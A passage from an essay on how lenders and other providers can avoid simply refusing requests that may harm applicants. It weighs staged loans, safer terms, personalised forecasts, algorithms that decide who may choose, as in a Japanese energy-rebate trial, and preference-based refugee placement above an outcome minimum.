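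A lender could also pay out a loan in stages and see how the borrower copes before committing the rest. *Dynamic Targeting* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues) found in an energy-rebate experiment that deciding in stages can do more good than deciding once, partly because the decision-maker learns along the way. But a lender would have to check how the business is doing as well as whether the borrower repays. The Egyptian owners kept repaying while their businesses shrank, so they would have qualified for even bigger loans on their repayment records.

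A system can also offer several loans and let the applicant choose. *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2026), which describes a field experiment on paying 6,800 adults to exercise, uses a menu designed so that people prefer the option meant for their type. A lender might offer a small loan with a low fee and a larger, more expensive one. An applicant who doubted she could manage the larger loan would then have a reason to take the smaller one.

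### Make the loan safer

Sometimes a provider can remove the danger and grant the whole request, much as free transport made the night shift in Dhaka safer. Lenders themselves create some of the dangers of borrowing. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a 2024 review, reports descriptive evidence of hidden prices, overcharging and predatory debt collection in small phone loans. A lender can stop these practices without predicting anything about the applicant.

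A system can also make a loan due on the borrower's payday. *Are Borrowers Paid to Repay* describes a 2021 experiment with 3,402 people in which a lending platform did this. The chance of a late payment fell by 5.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 19 percent. Moving the date costs the lender almost nothing, and the lender gets its money sooner.

But a safer loan can't solve a problem the loan didn't cause. A woman whose wages don't cover her rent will be short again next month, whatever day her loan payment is due.

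### Show her the forecast

A system can also give each applicant an individual prediction, unlike the payday envelopes, which carried the same messages for every borrower who got them. School-admission systems have tried this on a large scale. Felipe Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2022 on websites in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, that warned families when their list of schools left them at high risk of getting no place. Of the families warned, 22 percent added more schools. Those families' risk of getting no place fell by 58 percent, and their children went to schools that did more to raise test scores. The other 78 percent left their lists unchanged, and the websites accepted those lists.

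Those families learned their chance of getting a place, which is much easier to predict than whether a place will make a child's life better. A lender that showed the woman her welfare score would have to say something like, "People with your records end up 7 points lower with this loan on average, give or take 8." She might reasonably ignore that, but if she has been assuming that everyone copes, it could still make her reconsider.

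### Why her choice carries information

An applicant who reads the forecast can weigh it alongside things the lender doesn't know, such as whether her landlord will wait for the rent. The lender then learns something about her from her decision that isn't in her records.

Of 100 applicants who share her recorded features, the loan would lower the well-being of 60 by 10 points each and raise that of the other 40 by 5 each, as in the first section's example. The lender can't tell the two groups apart, but the applicants may be partly able to.

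| What the lender does | Helped by borrowing | Harmed by borrowing | Total change in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lends to all 100 | 40 | 60 | −400 |
| Refuses all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets them choose, and most judge well | 35 | 15 | +25 |
| Lets them choose, and many are too optimistic | 35 | 30 | −125 |

In the third row, 15 people take a loan that harms them and 5 turn down one that would have helped. Letting people choose still does slightly more good than refusing everyone, as it will whenever the people who go ahead gain on average.

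Whether an offer attracts the people whose participation would do the most good varies from case to case. Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2023), in *Selection on Welfare Gains*, offered consumers an electricity plan whose price changed with demand, and found that such people were more likely to sign up. *Rebate versus Matching, Again* (2026) compares two ways of subsidising gifts to charity that are worth the same to the giver. Matching would raise the amount the charity received by 322.5 yen for people who opted in and 72.9 yen for people who didn't. A rebate would raise it by 177.4 yen for people who opted in and 267.1 yen for people who didn't, though that difference could be due to chance. The way a provider presents an offer may therefore affect how well people sort themselves.

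A lender has more reason to rely on the choice of someone taking her sixth loan than of someone taking her first. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, by Allcott, Kim and colleagues, found that experienced payday borrowers, unlike beginners, are right on average about whether they will borrow again. But experience didn't help them predict their behavior in an unfamiliar situation. Borrowers who were offered $100 to stay out of payday debt for eight weeks expected the offer to cut their chance of borrowing again to 50 percent, but 70 percent borrowed.

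### Letting an algorithm decide who chooses

If some groups choose well and others badly, a model could help tell them apart. In *Choosing Who Chooses*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on 3,870 Japanese households in the summer of 2020. The households could earn a rebate of 100 yen (about $1) for each kilowatt-hour they saved on hot afternoons in one week of August. Joining could not cost them money, but running the scheme cost about 291 yen per household, so it was wasteful to enrol people who would save little.

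The researchers first divided the households at random, enrolling 1,486 in the scheme, leaving out 1,577 and letting 807 choose. Of those 807, 37 percent joined. Average welfare, meaning the value of the electricity saved minus the cost of the scheme, was 180.6 yen higher in the group that chose than in the group left out. Only the households that joined can have produced that gain, so they gained an average of 180.6 ÷ 0.3717, or about 486 yen each. Enrolling everyone raised average welfare by only 120.7 yen, so enrolling the households that would have stayed out must have lowered welfare by about (180.6 − 120.7) ÷ 0.6283, or 95 yen each.

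The same comparison works within any group of households that share features x. Let D be 1 for people who would join if they could choose and 0 for people who wouldn't. Then

gain from letting people choose, compared with leaving everyone out = P(D = 1 | x) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1, x]

gain from letting people choose, compared with enrolling everyone = −P(D = 0 | x) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 0, x].

Letting households choose whether to join is the best policy for a group when enrolling those that would join raises welfare and enrolling those that would decline lowers it. This assumes that a household responds to the rebate in the same way whether or not it chose to join.

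The algorithm then searched for the best way to sort households, using their income, how many people were at home on weekdays, how confident they were about saving energy, and two measures of when they used electricity. It enrolled 31 percent, left out 24 percent and let 45 percent choose.

| Policy | Average gain per household, in yen |
|---|---|
| Enrol everyone | 120.7 |
| Let everyone choose | 180.6 |
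| Algorithm enrols some and leaves out the rest | 186.4 |
| Algorithm enrols some, leaves out some and lets the rest choose | 477.0 |

The last policy gained 356 yen more than enrolling everyone and 296 yen more than letting everyone choose. When the algorithm let households choose, their decisions were a much better guide than their records to whether enrolling them would raise welfare. Enrolling those who chose to join would raise welfare by 2,203 yen each, while enrolling those who declined would lower it by 742 yen each.

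The estimates come from applying the rule to data simulated from the same experiment, and they depend on how one corrects for the algorithm's tendency to pick groups that did well by luck. In a 2023 draft, Ida and colleagues reported the last two figures in the table as 387.8 and 551.4 yen, so the estimated benefit of adding choice was much smaller.

A lender couldn't copy the whole scheme, because it can't enrol people in a loan they don't want. It could let some applicants choose and refuse the rest. Under the first formula, it would do this by measuring the loan's effect on people who still want it after seeing the forecast. An ordinary welfare score averages the effect over everyone with the same features. In the example of 100 applicants, that average is −4 points, but the 50 people who go ahead in the third row gain half a point each.

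But the Japanese results are a weak argument for the refusals. Ida and colleagues measured savings for society rather than the benefit to each household, and the households they would exclude would only miss a payment. Even by that measure, the evidence for denying those households a choice was thin. Those that chose to join would lower welfare by an estimated 738 yen each, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1,795 yen to a gain of 319.

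### Honouring preferences above a minimum

When places are limited, a system can't give everyone their first choice. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, adapted the refugee-placement algorithm to take account of where people want to live. An official sets a minimum for the average predicted outcome, such as the chance of finding work. The system puts people in a random order and gives each in turn the place they rank highest, as long as that place has room and everyone else can still be placed in a way that meets the minimum. If none of the places a person ranked meets both conditions, the system places her at the end, wherever will raise the average most.

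Suppose an official must place three refugees in three cities with room for one each, and wants their average chance of finding a job to be at least 45 percent. The three chances must then add up to at least 135 percent.

| | Geneva | Bern | Lugano | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | 60% | 50% | 20% | Lugano, Bern, Geneva |
| Bilal | 50% | 30% | 40% | Geneva, Bern, Lugano |
| Selam | 30% | 60% | 50% | Bern, Lugano, Geneva |

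Amal goes first and wants Lugano. If she gets it, the highest possible total is 20 + 50 + 60 = 130, with Bilal in Geneva and Selam in Bern. That is too low, so the system tries her second choice, Bern. With Bilal in Geneva and Selam in Lugano, the total is 150, an average of 50 percent, so Amal gets Bern. Bilal then gets Geneva, his first choice, and Selam gets Lugano, her second.

All three could have had their first choice if the official had accepted an average of 43 percent. An algorithm that considered only jobs would have reached an average of 53 percent by sending Amal to Geneva and Bilal to Lugano, the cities they had each ranked last.

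Amal can't do better by lying about her preferences, because the cities open to her when her turn comes don't depend on her ranking. But the order matters. If Selam had gone first, she would have got Bern, and the other two would have got their last choices. Acharya and colleagues suggest starting with people whose prospects vary least from place to place, since giving them what they want lowers the average least.

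The researchers tried the rule on records of 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in 2016. Nobody had asked the families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences from where similar refugees had stayed or moved away.

| | Predicted employment | Families in one of their top three places |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly by preference | 41% | 25% |
| Only by predicted employment | 52% | 15% |

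The officials' actual placements had led to 34 percent employment, so even the version that mostly followed preferences looked better than existing practice. The places families seemed to prefer were almost unrelated to the places where they were most likely to find work. Acharya and colleagues suggest telling refugees their job prospects in each place before they rank them, which might lead them to prefer places where they are more likely to find work.

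The minimum protects the average forecast, but it can hurt individuals. Because the system kept Amal out of Lugano, Selam lost a place in Bern, which she preferred and where she had a better chance of a job. With only one applicant and no shortage of places, the average is her own forecast, so the rule rejects any choice that falls below the minimum, which is a protective refusal if the minimum is there for her sake.

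### Comparing the options

| Option | Harm prevented | Choice kept | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn, then grant | Probably modest | All | Printing, and some lost business |
| Delay | Fewer defaults; effect on well-being unknown | All, but later | Customers may go elsewhere |
| Offer less | Large for some businesses; may backfire when half is no use | Part | Lost interest |
| Make it safer | Depends on whether the terms cause the harm | All | Almost nothing for a new due date, more for a lower price |
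| Show the forecast | Untested here for welfare scores | All | Building and explaining the model |
| Let an algorithm decide who chooses | Promising for energy rebates | All for some people, none for others | A large trial |
| Honour preferences above a minimum | Protects the average, not each person | Shrinks as the minimum rises | Collecting preferences and outcomes |

A lender considering a one-month loan could show the applicant the model's forecast, state the loan's cost in pounds, and set the due date on her payday. These steps cost little and take nothing away from her, so a lender that refuses her without trying them has little claim to be acting for her good.

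In some cases, none of these measures would work. Suppose the woman has read the forecast and understands it, needs the full rent by tonight, and is wrong about being able to manage. Another warning wouldn't help, she would lose the flat if she had to wait or got only half the money, and better terms wouldn't make up for wages that are too low. If a partner is forcing her to borrow, her choice isn't evidence of what is good for her, and he would still get the money from a safer loan. A gambler who has never asked to exclude himself may want the money just as much after a week's delay. And if the law forbids the loan because she is unlikely to repay it, her informed consent doesn't make it legal, though a smaller loan might pass the check. When the law leaves the decision to the lender and nothing milder will work, the lender has to grant the request or refuse it.
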